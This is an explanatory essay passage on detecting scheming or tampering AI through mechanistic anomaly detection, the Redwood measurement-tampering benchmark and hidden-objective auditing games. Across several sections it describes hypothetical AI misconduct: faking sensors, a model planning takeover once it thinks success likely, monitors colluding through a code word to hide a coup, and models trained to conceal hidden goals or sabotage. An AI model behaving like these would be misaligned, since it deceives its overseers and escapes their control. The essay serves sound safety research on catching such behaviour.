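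Jenner suggests that adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) altered slightly to make a model get them wrong, may be a better test. Nobody trained the model to make these mistakes, so they are closer to misbehavior that first appears in use. The results are mixed here too. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier but did no better than chance on one built to resist such images. Keenan and colleagues, working offline with an ordinary classifier that had no backdoor, scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on four kinds of attack.

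## When good behavior is new

Most experiments so far measure how well a detector catches new bad behavior. A capable system will also do good things it has never done before, and a detector that flags these as readily as tampering would be of limited use. ARC saw this problem when it proposed the technique, and considered it much more severe than the false alarms its worst-case rule can raise on ordinary inputs.

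### Three routes to a safe-looking diamond

ARC describes three ways in which the vault's diamond can appear safe:

1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defense stops them.
3. Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors to hide the theft.

Suppose the diamond appears safe only by the first route in the trusted set. ARC thinks its method can probably tell the third route, tampering, from the second, a clever defense. But the method may also be able to tell the second from the first. If so, the detector would flag a clever defense as anomalous, just as it would flag tampering.

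Lowering the threshold $\varepsilon$ protected the rarely used inner gate from false alarms in the earlier example with five reasons, but it doesn't help with a defense that has never occurred. Such a defense accounts for none of the behavior, so the worst-case rule can leave it out at any $\varepsilon$ above zero. People could add examples of defenses to the trusted set, and the detector would then pass defenses of those kinds. But they can add only the ones they have thought of, and a very capable guard is useful largely because it would think of others.

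David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives an extreme example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place. No trusted example involved nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would classify this defense as normal and camera tampering as anomalous.

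His colleagues at ARC agreed that a detector that had only examples to work from would flag the nanobots, but they disagreed about how strange an event must be to trigger an alarm. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while others expected alarms only in more outlandish cases. He adds that this may not be a meaningful disagreement, since nobody has an algorithm to argue about. The *TMT* detector for robots provides a little evidence, since it flagged few harmless runs in tests that included new tasks. But those tasks were simulated and used the same robot, so they were more like the new drill than the nanobot battle.

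A commenter on ARC's proposal argued that novelty is the typical case. If people want a safe cure for a cancer that nobody can treat, they have no trusted examples of it working. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy, but the cause of their health can be new. A detector should therefore allow new causes of the good outcome and flag only new causes that lead to the sensor readings without it. Christiano was more confident that the problem without novelty was worth solving first than that ARC's strategy for handling novelty would work.

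### When it is enough to flag everything unfamiliar

Some uses of a detector don't require this distinction. ARC suggests that for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training and turns on its operators later, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people oversee it. The operators only need to catch the model when it turns, and they may be willing to put up with many false alarms to do so. (This assumes that the turn involves a new mechanism, which is less clear if the model schemed throughout training.)

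Suppose an AI takes 100,000 actions a day and one in a thousand uses a mechanism absent from the trusted set, so the detector flags 100 a day. If each takes an hour to check, about a dozen full-time reviewers can do the work. A broader trusted set would reduce the load because more of the AI's ordinary work would be familiar. Reviewers must be able to determine, given enough effort, whether an action is harmful, and it must be possible to delay the action safely while they check.

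Reviewers may be unable to understand the hardest vault plans, however much effort they put in. When they can't follow a plan, they learn from the alarm only that it is unusual. They could reject every flagged plan they can't follow. ARC points out that the system might still perform at a superhuman level, because it could choose plans that no person understands but that keep the diamond on camera through a familiar mechanism. But this policy would rule out good new defenses along with new kinds of tampering.

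To avoid this, a detector has to generalize correctly from easy cases, which people can vouch for, to hard ones, which they can't. ARC considers this absolutely necessary for eliciting latent knowledge. It is a much stricter requirement than noticing novelty. The easy-to-hard tests on quirky models suggest that activation-based detectors don't reliably meet it.

### Where two sensors' histories meet

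ARC doesn't think the problem can be solved with a single sensor. The diamond's safety is one event in a chain that ends in the sensor reading, and nothing about the reading singles out that event from the ones before it. A second sensor, such as the pressure plate under the diamond in ARC's example, may single it out.

If the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. Traced back, the causes of the two readings meet at the diamond, whether no thief came or a clever defense stopped one. If a thief has tampered with both sensors, the camera's reading traces back through a fake picture and the plate's through a fake weight, and the two chains of causes meet only at the thief.

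ARC turns this into a detector by adding a requirement to the worst-case rule:

1. Find an explanation of why, on the trusted set, the camera and the plate so often both show an undisturbed diamond.
2. Keep every sub-explanation that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of this joint behavior on the trusted set.
3. On the new input, discard any sub-explanation that fails to explain the camera reading by itself or the plate reading by itself.
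4. From those left, take the one that explains the least of the relationship between the two readings. The amount it explains is the score.

A rough calculation shows why the trusted set treats the two sources of agreement differently. Let $s$ be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is gone, and let $t$ be the amount that tampering adds to each reading. Both sensors then read $s + t$. If $s$ and $t$ are uncorrelated,

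$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{camera}, \text{plate}) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(t).$$

Suppose that the diamond is safe on 90% of trusted nights, and that on the others a thief takes it in full view. The model also gives tampering a probability of one in 10,000, and tampering adds 1 to both readings. Then $\mathrm{Var}(s) = 0.09$ and $\mathrm{Var}(t) \approx 0.0001$, so the diamond accounts for about 99.9% of the covariance. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, a sub-explanation can leave out tampering as a source of agreement between the sensors, but it can't leave out the diamond. (The trusted set needs those visible thefts. If the diamond were always there, $s$ would never vary and could not account for any covariance.)

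Suppose a new defense saves the diamond. Under the original rule, a sub-explanation could omit the link from the defense to the diamond's safety, because no trusted example uses it. Step 3 rules this out, since without that link nothing explains why the camera shows a diamond. With the link included, the sub-explanation implies that the diamond is safe, and explaining the trusted set already requires the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors. The sub-explanation therefore explains the agreement, and the defense passes.

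With tampering, step 3 requires one link from the robber to the camera and another from the robber to the plate. Neither step 3 nor the trusted set requires the link that explains why the two fakes agree, so the rule leaves it out. The agreement then has no explanation, and the detector raises an alarm.

ARC thought this could plausibly work for simple explanations of the kind covariance propagation provides, but put it aside until the details of explanation and attribution were clearer. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar idea with an imaginary assistant who understands how the predictor works only on trusted inputs. The assistant follows the computation behind the first sensor's predicted reading, then guesses what the other sensors will show. If the computation passes through the part that normally tracks the diamond,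 the assistant can guess that the others will show a diamond too. If someone has faked the first reading, the computation is unfamiliar and the assistant has no basis for a guess.

They also point out that the predictor may use entirely different structure on untrusted inputs, which is a weakness of the approach. If the predictor tracks the diamond through the battle with the same internal variable it uses on quiet nights, the nanobot defense should pass because the two histories share that variable. If it represents the diamond differently during a battle, the defense will look like tampering.

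The two readings can also share a cause other than the diamond. If the thief leaves a replica with the right appearance and weight, that one object causes both readings. The detector will flag the replica if the explanation has a term for "the diamond is there", but perhaps not if the term is closer to "something like a diamond is there". Both terms fit the trusted set equally well if it contains no replicas. More sensors would narrow down the possible terms, and ARC expects the real world to offer a far richer set of relationships than two sensors do.

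### Taking a plan apart

Matolcsi describes a later ARC proposal, which he thinks grew out of the two-sensor idea. Half-finished tampering tends to leave the sensors in disagreement, so the predictor forecasts the sensor readings for the complete plan, then for versions with different sets of actions removed. If the sensors disagree in any forecast, the detector flags the plan.

The table shows this for two simple plans against a thief. The honest plan locks the inner gate, which stops the thief, and sounds an alarm, which wouldn't be enough on its own. The tampering plan plays old footage to the camera and puts a weight on the plate.

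| Actions kept | Honest plan: camera, plate | Tampering plan: camera, plate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | safe, safe | safe, safe |
| First only | safe, safe | safe, gone |
| Second only | gone, gone | gone, safe |
| Neither | gone, gone | gone, gone |

If someone carries out the honest plan badly, for example with half the guard's nanobots missing, they may lose the diamond, but both sensors will show the loss. This test doesn't compare the plan with trusted examples, so novelty alone shouldn't trigger it. In this respect the proposal answers the nanobot objection better than triangulation does, although it is hardly anomaly detection any more.

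A plan with 40 actions has over a trillion subsets, too many to try. Matolcsi isn't very worried, because an efficient search may be enough. In the table, half of the subsets expose the tampering. If faking each sensor took ten separate steps, about one random subset in 500 would leave one fake complete and break the other, so a few thousand random subsets would very probably include one that does.

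Matolcsi is more concerned that nobody knows how to remove the right things. If a plan were written in English, one could delete sentences from it, but the plans that matter may be in a form no person can read. Crude deletions might still reveal something. A related experiment adds noise to the model's activations to see whether signs of deception appear, and Matolcsi considers such work very promising. But he complains that ARC never worked out how its explanations would make the deletions more principled.

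A different problem arises if the AI's whole plan is to pay a crew to fake both sensors. Both sensors show a diamond with that action and the theft without it, so no subset of the plan's actions makes them disagree. The same is true if the AI builds another AI to do the tampering. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC's answer is to delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works, rather than parts of the plan. "The crew will fake the camera" and "the crew will fake the plate" are separate parts of that explanation, so deleting one should make the sensors disagree.

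But an explanation of an honest defense also has parts, such as the fact that gravity is constant, and Matolcsi has no idea what the predictor would forecast if that part were removed. It could easily forecast that the diamond stays in view of the camera but no longer presses on the plate, and the detector would then flag an honest plan. Matolcsi says he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that some version of it may make sense.

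Matolcsi's last objection concerns a thief who also tampers with sensors. The AI honestly protects the diamond, the camera and the plate. If only its protection of the diamond and the camera is removed, the thief steals the diamond and fakes the picture but can't reach the plate. The sensor readings then conflict, so the detector flags the AI's plan. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

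Roger and colleagues have their own version of the idea, that failed attempts at tampering leave evidence behind, and they concede the same point about it. They add that other people's tampering is irrelevant in most of the scenarios they have in mind. That is fair for a coding model whose tests no outsider can touch, but not for a vault, which is built to keep out thieves who might tamper with it.

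In theory, triangulation handles both cases. The hired crew's two fakes both trace back to the hiring rather than to the diamond, while the honest guard's readings still trace back to the diamond. However, triangulation needs an explanation of the predictor, which nobody can produce. The deletion test in its simplest form needs only a good predictor and a plan that can be divided into parts.

### The measurement-tampering benchmark

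In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets to test rough versions of both ideas. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the detector's builders don't see during training. The trusted examples are easy, and their measurements always match the true answer. In the untrusted examples, the measurements are sometimes all positive when the true answer is no. They call these cases "fake positives", and cases where the positive measurements are right "real positives".

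| Dataset | True answer to find | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a Python list still contain the diamond? | The contents' greatest shine and hardness, and whether the printed vault mentions a diamond | Code from 29 easy templates |
| Generated stories | Does the AI in the story reach its profit target? | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transactions | Simple stories with fewer variations |
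| Text properties | Does a passage meet a condition that triggers three edits? | Whether the edited passage has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | A separate set of conditions, without misleading edits |
| Function correctness | Is a Python function correct? | Whether it passes each test | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. But in many of the untrusted stories, the AI makes money by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering even when the profit is real.

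A detector's score is its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. Both kinds come from the untrusted set, so a detector can't do well just by flagging unfamiliar inputs unless the fake positives are less familiar than the real ones. This makes the benchmark a more direct test of the three-route problem than most backdoor experiments are.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model on each dataset to predict the measurements. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They then tried several ways to turn the predictor into a detector, most of which train a probe on its activations:

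- **Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. The hope is that it will also recognize tampering that succeeded.
- **Dirtiness probing** separates trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that the fake ones look less like trusted examples than the real ones do.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the direction in the activations that encodes whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set.
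- **Exclusion fine-tuning** trains the whole model to predict each measurement on all the data. It also trains the model to predict whether *all* the measurements are positive, but leaves out untrusted examples where they are.

Exclusion fine-tuning is the closest to triangulation. A model might predict that all the measurements are positive because of a shared internal variable for the diamond, or because of separate clues that someone has tampered with each measurement. Training omits the examples in which the separate clues would add up to a positive prediction, so the model may never learn to base that prediction on them. It can still learn to use the diamond variable, because the trusted examples support that connection.

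On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. All four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true answers, as a ceiling. They write in the results that none of the four methods came close to it, but a summary table in the same paper lists them as close to matching it.

The detectors did about as well on code with actions absent from the training data, which is some evidence that they could handle novelty. The evaluation omitted cases where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even if the diamond were missing, so the scores don't cover tampering that made no difference to the outcome.

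These scores don't require a threshold, but Roger and colleagues also tried to set one without labels. They modeled the detector's scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fake positives and one for real ones, and aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. Their thresholds let through 3.8% and 3.5% with the two best probes. They warn that real-world data may form more than two clusters, which would make it harder to set a threshold this way.

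Exclusion fine-tuning probably worked for a different reason than intended. When Roger and colleagues kept only the part that predicts whether all the measurements are positive, the score was 0.90, about the same as before. So the separate predictions seem to have contributed little, although the argument for the method relies on them. In another check, replacing Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters barely changed the detectors' scores, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in this dataset rather than a general understanding of code.

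The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the three probing methods beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. A simpler probe, trained on the trusted stories to predict whether all the measurements were positive, scored well below 0.5. What it learned from the easy cases led it to rank the hard ones backwards, which is a risk when people have to rely on easy cases. On text properties, the evidence and dirtiness probes improved on the baselines, but no method did so on function correctness.

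Roger and colleagues suspect that the last two datasets lack the structure the methods need. If a burglar fools only one of two cameras, the disagreement is good evidence of tampering, but a function that passes four tests and fails the fifth usually just has a bug.

Even where disagreement is good evidence, examples of it may become scarce, because an AI that learns to avoid visible inconsistencies will produce few failed attempts for a probe to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could tamper with some of the measurements by hand, or train a copy of the model to tamper in a safer environment. They did neither in this work. They scripted or prompted the tampering, and no model was trying to evade detection. They recommend that the next step be to train an agent with an incentive to tamper.

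Most later experiments have used other tests. EleutherAI's experiments with quirky models, for example, don't show whether triangulation or the deletion test would work, because each model gave a single answer and there were no separate measurements to compare.

ARC's theoretical work has also changed direction. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that Matolcsi's earlier critique leaves out much of what ARC now considers central to its agenda. ARC now plans to give an estimator of the model's behavior a description of the inputs the model is likely to face. This description could include situations that no trusted example covers. But somebody would have to write it, and if nobody has thought of nanobots, it may leave out the nanobot robbery too.

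## If the model has one stable hidden objective

Methods that look for an objective should do best on a model with a single stable, hidden objective. The Alignment Research Center's paperclip model, which predicts videos accurately until it can help a robot rebellion, is an example. MAD is at a disadvantage here because it assumes the model had acceptable reasons for its trusted outputs, and this model was scheming when it produced all of them. A detector can at most detect when the model switches from predicting accurately to helping the rebellion.

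The detector may not notice even that, because the model's aim is the same before and after the turn. If the "reason" for an output is the aim it serves, the reason hasn't changed. Filan raised this problem with Xu, using chess as an example. Someone who learns chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, but at a very high level their reasoning has the same structure as before. A detector that lets an AI learn new games would have to describe reasoning at about that level. But at that level, a scheming AI has also been doing one thing all along, waiting until it can take over.

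### A decision that never varied in training

Christiano's reply, in ARC's 2022 proposal, is that different variables drive the outputs in the two cases. MAD asks why an output differs from the average, and a constant aim cannot make one output differ from another. A small formula shows what can. Let the model's output be

$$y = h + d\,v,$$

where $h$ is the honest answer, $v$ is the deviation from it that would best serve the hidden aim, and $d$ is 1 if the model decides to deviate and 0 if it doesn't. On every trusted input $d$ is 0, so all the variation in $y$ comes from $h$. The model may well work out a useful lie each time, in which case $v$ varies too, but multiplying it by zero removes its effect.

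The table applies the resampling test from causal scrubbing, which overwrites $d$ with its value on some trusted input.

| Input | $h$ | $v$ | $d$ | Output | Output after overwriting $d$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New, honest | −0.9 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| New, the turn | −0.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

An output of 0.8 would be unremarkable if honest answers usually fell between −1 and 1, so someone who watched only the outputs would miss the turn, but the gap reveals it. ARC's worst-case rule also detects the turn, because leaving out the term $dv$ loses nothing on the trusted set and is therefore allowed however small $\varepsilon$ is.

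The argument also applies to an AI with no hidden objective. ARC considers one that predicts honestly but thinks it may be in a simulation built to influence predictors like it. In ordinary conditions it predicts well, but at a few key moments it concludes that the simulators are about to introduce an error, and it predicts that error. As with the paperclip model, ARC expects a detector to flag this AI because a conclusion that never affected its outputs in training now does.

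The formula makes the case look easier than it is, since it gives the decision its own variable. A planner would have to compute $d$ from something. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at −10, and another day of honest service at 1. If $p$ is its estimate of the chance of success, it turns when

$$100p - 10(1-p) > 1,$$

which means when $p$ is above 0.1. In training $p$ stays between 0 and 0.05, and the comparison always favors honesty. One day $p$ is 0.3 and the model turns. It has run the same comparison every day with the same values, and a detector that treats the whole comparison as one mechanism will find nothing new. A detector that has recorded only the result, "honesty is better", will find that the result no longer holds. Filan's objection and Christiano's reply are both correct about this planner, and they differ in how finely they divide it.

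### Why "it serves the aim" is not enough

Jenner sees the same difficulty. The AI behaves well in training and attempts a takeover for the same reason, which is that it is pursuing its own goals. He replies that this reason alone is not enough for a detector, because an explanation should also account for why the AI judges a particular output to be good for its goals. He hopes that a good enough explanation would have to mention whether the AI believes it can currently take over.

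This is a good reply to the coarse version of the objection. "The model does whatever serves its aim" doesn't imply that the model will forecast footage accurately. The explanation also needs the fact that lying wouldn't serve the aim, which in the example means that $p$ is below 0.1. When the model starts lying, that fact is false.

However, a longer explanation that includes the entire comparison would also suffice on the trusted set, and it would account for the turn too. As with subgraphs, the detector has to use the smallest sufficient explanation, which replaces the comparison with its fixed result. Jenner's reply therefore works only with a search that reliably finds small explanations, and no such search exists for large networks.

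He gives a second example in which the dividing line is easier to see. Some AIs monitor others and report any wrongdoing, and people train the monitors by staging fake coups for them to report. All the AIs secretly want a real coup. The arrangement fails if they can use a code word that only an AI would know to tell one another that a coup is real, because a monitor that sees the word will report that all is well. In trusted cases, whether the monitor has spotted bad behavior is enough to explain its report. During the real coup, it spots bad behavior but doesn't report it, and the code word is a crucial part of the reason. A detector can pick up this change even though the monitor's loyalties are the same in both cases, because the detector can look for the reason behind the report without having to explain why the monitor follows its rules.

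Jenner admits that a trusted set full of outputs from a scheming AI "certainly feels scary". He would not rely on MAD as the only defense in such a case unless he were highly confident in the particular method.

### Two objections from inside the project

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who came up with the nanobot robbery example, is very unsure that any of this will work. If the builders define the usual reasons narrowly, he expects many false alarms on harmless new situations. If they define them broadly, a schemer that betrays its operators does so for the usual reason, because it has always taken whichever action was most useful at the moment for gaining power in the long run. He accepts that a definition between the two might catch the schemer without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believed one had to exist.

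The $d$ example shows that a fine enough description separates the turn from the trusted outputs, but it doesn't answer him, because it doesn't show that the same description would let harmless changes pass. Any other quantity that happened to be constant in training will raise the same alarm the first time it changes, as the year does in Xu's example. This may be acceptable when the model being overseen is a schemer, if people have the resources to check every alarm.

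A very fine description does little harm in one setting, where new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set. Xu pointed out that a detector can then flag everything it hasn't seen before, and its builders can reduce the false alarms by collecting more samples. He had in mind an AI that defects at random, perhaps once in a billion inputs. A model with a plan is more likely to wait for some sign that training is over. That sign will usually be a difference between the new inputs and the old ones, so the model will tend to defect when everything else is changing too.

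Matolcsi's other objection is that the model may already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion in training. The turn would then not be fully unprecedented. How much this matters depends on how large the acts are as well as how frequent. Suppose that $d$ is 1 on a share $q$ of the trusted inputs, that $v$ averages zero, and that $h$, $d$ and $v$ are independent. The fraction of the variance in $y$ that comes from subversion is

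$$\frac{q\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(h) + q\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}.$$

Suppose $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is 1 and the model deviates on 5% of trusted inputs. If a typical deviation is a tenth of the size of the normal variation, then $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ is 0.01 and the fraction is about 0.0005. This is below $\varepsilon = 0.005$, so the worst-case rule can still leave subversion out and will flag the turn. If the deviations are as large as the normal variation, the fraction is about 0.05. No plausibly good sub-explanation can omit deviations that large, so the rule does not flag the turn.

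This is somewhat reassuring, since people are most likely to notice large deviations when they assemble the trusted set. But nobody would know $q$, and an operator who raised $\varepsilon$ to be safe would flag more rare, harmless mechanisms along with the bad ones. In the closest experiment, Keenan and colleagues put a backdoor's trigger into 5% of the trusted images, which weakened their detector without disabling it, but that backdoor was not designed to keep its deviations small. Matolcsi also doubts that any training set can be diverse enough and still free of misbehavior. The detector needs diversity to keep false alarms down, but each new kind of example could also introduce subversion.

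A detector catches this model's switch from honesty to subversion if its explanation records the choice of honesty as a fixed result and if subversion on the trusted set accounts for less than $\varepsilon$ of the behavior. The operators also have to tolerate an alarm whenever something else that was fixed in training changes. It is easy to write down networks that meet the first condition and networks that don't. Nobody knows whether trained networks meet it, partly because nobody has the explanations.

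### Watching only part of the system

Xu suggested avoiding the choice between a narrow and a broad definition by applying the detector to only part of the system. A system might have a policy that proposes an action, a predictor that forecasts what the cameras will show, and a classifier that decides whether the forecast contains a diamond. Filan asked what would happen if the devil appeared and the AI could save the diamond only by beating him at chess. The policy's reasoning would be new, because it had never involved chess before. Xu replied that the detector could ignore the policy, take the proposed action as given, and check only whether the forecast shows a diamond for the normal reason.

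In a single large network, someone first has to find the part that evaluates plans and separate it from the part that generates them. Filan objected that this seems about as hard as working out the network's mechanisms. This search also comes close to looking for a goal slot. The separation might be feasible if the network had a clean slot and engine, but MAD would then depend on the assumption it was meant to avoid.

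Xu's alternative was an evaluator separate from the policy. It would have to foresee an action's consequences as well as the policy does, or the policy could exploit something the evaluator missed. Xu briefly mentioned eliciting latent knowledge but otherwise had no answer to how anyone would establish this, and he didn't think the idea was particularly plausible. The evaluator would not help with the paperclip model, because in that case the predictor itself is scheming.

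### What it would take to read the aim

The alternative is to find the aim itself, which could be done at any time because a stable objective is present from early in training. Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search is the most literal version. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* lists some practical demands besides a general-purpose search process and a suitable internal concept. The target is unlikely to exist as a single concept, so people would probably have to compose it in the AI's internal language. They would probably also have to repeat the retargeting during training, starting when the search process is only partly formed, because otherwise a misaligned AI might emerge first.

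In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth explains that a capable search process calls itself on smaller problems. An AI trying to build a factory searches for a site, and to do that it searches for a map. He means the outermost search, which has the objective that matters, and the inner searches should stay as they are. Someone who found an inner search and read its objective as "obtain a map" would be correct about that search but would not learn the AI's overall objective.

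Another commenter doubts that efficient search is retargetable, citing the chess program Stockfish. Its search is fast because it uses specialized rules for judging which moves are likely to win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth thinks that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide for getting between any two points.

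This dispute matters less for someone who only wants to know the model's aim. Retargeting has to leave the network with shortcuts that suit its new goal, while reading only has to identify the old one. If Stockfish's shortcuts are all about winning, they are further evidence that its aim is to win. Reading a single hidden objective should therefore be easier than changing it, though it still requires very good tools. One commenter points out that partial interpretability is useless for retargeting, but that it would already help in a debate between two AIs if one could show that particular neurons in the other were active. A deceptive model might also learn to disguise its target from the tools.

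### Auditing for a hidden objective

Auditors can look for a model's hidden objective without knowing where the network stores it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the auditing game, a test that Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed in 2025. A red team builds a model with a known flaw, and auditors who haven't been told the flaw try to find it. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that grades answers during training) and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the trained model found its hidden objective.

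People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore uses AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data solved the game 13% of the time, and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The developers also used this game while building the agents, so these rates may overstate how well the method works.

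Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools had helped in earlier rounds by letting the auditor trace odd behavior back to the training data that caused it. This approach relied heavily on the training data, which is a serious limitation here because the data behind a real hidden aim might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

Anthropic's newer method gets closer to reading the aim from the network. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation $a$ into a short text $z$, and the other learns to turn the text back into an activation $\hat{a}(z)$. They train both to make

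$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a}(z) \rVert^2$$

small. The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild the activation must contain most of what was in it. The rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variance. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true or even readable, so they start both copies on ordinary text summaries and penalize large departures from readable prose. They also tested whether the text has anything to do with what the model does. When a model was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the text to mention a mouse, turned the edit into a change in the activations, and got a new rhyme about half the time.

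Auditors then used this method on the model from the 2025 game. The model has dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, and the auditor wins by naming the single motive behind them all. Anthropic reports that the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and no access to the data that implanted the motive. Without the method, the auditor won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is the strongest evidence so far that someone can recover a hidden objective from a network's activations, but the success rate is still low. If separate runs each succeeded 15% of the time, twenty runs would have a 96% chance of at least one success, but the auditor would also have about seventeen wrong answers and no obvious way to pick out the right one.

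A wrong answer may be hard to recognize. The texts sometimes include invented details. Anyone can check the transcript to see whether the user mentioned a white jacket, but Anthropic acknowledges that claims about the model's own processing, such as its motives, are harder to verify. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the copy that writes the text is a full language model, so it can infer things that aren't in the activation, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the text. An auditor who reads "this model wants good grades from its reward model" may be reading a plausible guess. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and confirms them by other means.

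### How far the audits resemble this case

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on a much wider range of targets. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them further not to confess. An AI investigator succeeded if any of its 10 guesses at the behavior was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, and didn't look inside the network.

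Tools that do look inside the model raised the investigator's success rate on the easier targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on average for models with the stronger training against confession. The hardest models had this stronger training and had learned their behavior from example conversations. On these, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to catch a schemer, which would presumably be better at concealment than a model trained on a few thousand examples of not confessing.

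*Pando* (2026) still gives a reason to keep working on internal tools. It fine-tunes a language model to follow a decision tree and controls whether the model's explanations of its decisions are faithful, missing or false. When the explanations are faithful, asking the model works at least as well as any internal method. Internal access helps only when the method isolates the features that affect the decision, and the promising results come from gradient-based attribution on models whose explanations are missing or false. The case of false explanations is the relevant one for a scheming model, although a small decision tree is very different from a plan to take over.

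Auditors in these tests also have clues that the paperclip model wouldn't provide. The model in the 2025 game shows signs of its hidden objective in dozens of small ways, and most of the behaviors in *AuditBench* appear in ordinary use if a user asks about the right subject. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an auditing agent examine three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, along with two benign ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model, but the saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal what they were doing. None of these tests used a model that behaves perfectly until it acts on its hidden objective, which would leave the auditor with only the model's internal state to go on.

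### Before the model turns

A successful audit of the paperclip model, or a successful reading of its search target, would reveal the aim while the model was still behaving well, and people could decide not to deploy it or try to repair it. MAD would reveal nothing at that stage, because the trusted set consists of outputs like the ones the model is producing. A detector that works correctly raises no alarm until the first input on which $d$ is 1, and the operators then have to stop the resulting action before it takes effect.

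Auditors might also detect that a model is tracking whether it is being watched. Anthropic's activation texts suggested that Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, where it never said so. On real conversations the figure was below 1%. Nobody can compare these readings with what the model believed, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they fell when the researchers rewrote test inputs to be more realistic, as accurate readings should. A belief that it is being tested is the sort of thing that $p$ would depend on, and a schemer would need it, but having that belief does not mean that a model has a plan.

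In principle, the explanation behind a detector could also give a warning. In discussing the AI that plans to defect on day 50, Xu imagined someone who looks at the system during training, sees that it checks the date, asks why, and so finds the plan weeks in advance. But a detector built on the smallest sufficient subgraph leaves out the date check, since it never affects a trusted output. To use it as a warning, somebody would have to keep the unused parts of the network and work out what they do, which is the work MAD was designed to avoid.

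## If the model is a bundle of heuristics

Someone with good enough tools could find the paperclip model's aim, but the rule-following vault guard has no such aim to find. Whether trained models resemble the first or the second is an empirical question, and researchers have found both heuristics and planning inside real networks. The networks they understand best are small or play games, so the answer for large, capable agents is still uncertain.

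### Heuristics for arithmetic

Shard theory gives one reason to expect heuristics. If rewards shape networks the way Pope and Turner think they shape people, a network rewarded in many situations will acquire many separate influences on its behavior, and these need not merge into a single goal. This is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't rule out planners, because rewards earned by planning would strengthen planning.

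The best direct evidence comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models rely on neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers, rather than subtracting digit by digit as a schoolchild would. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Each adds a little to the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the highest.

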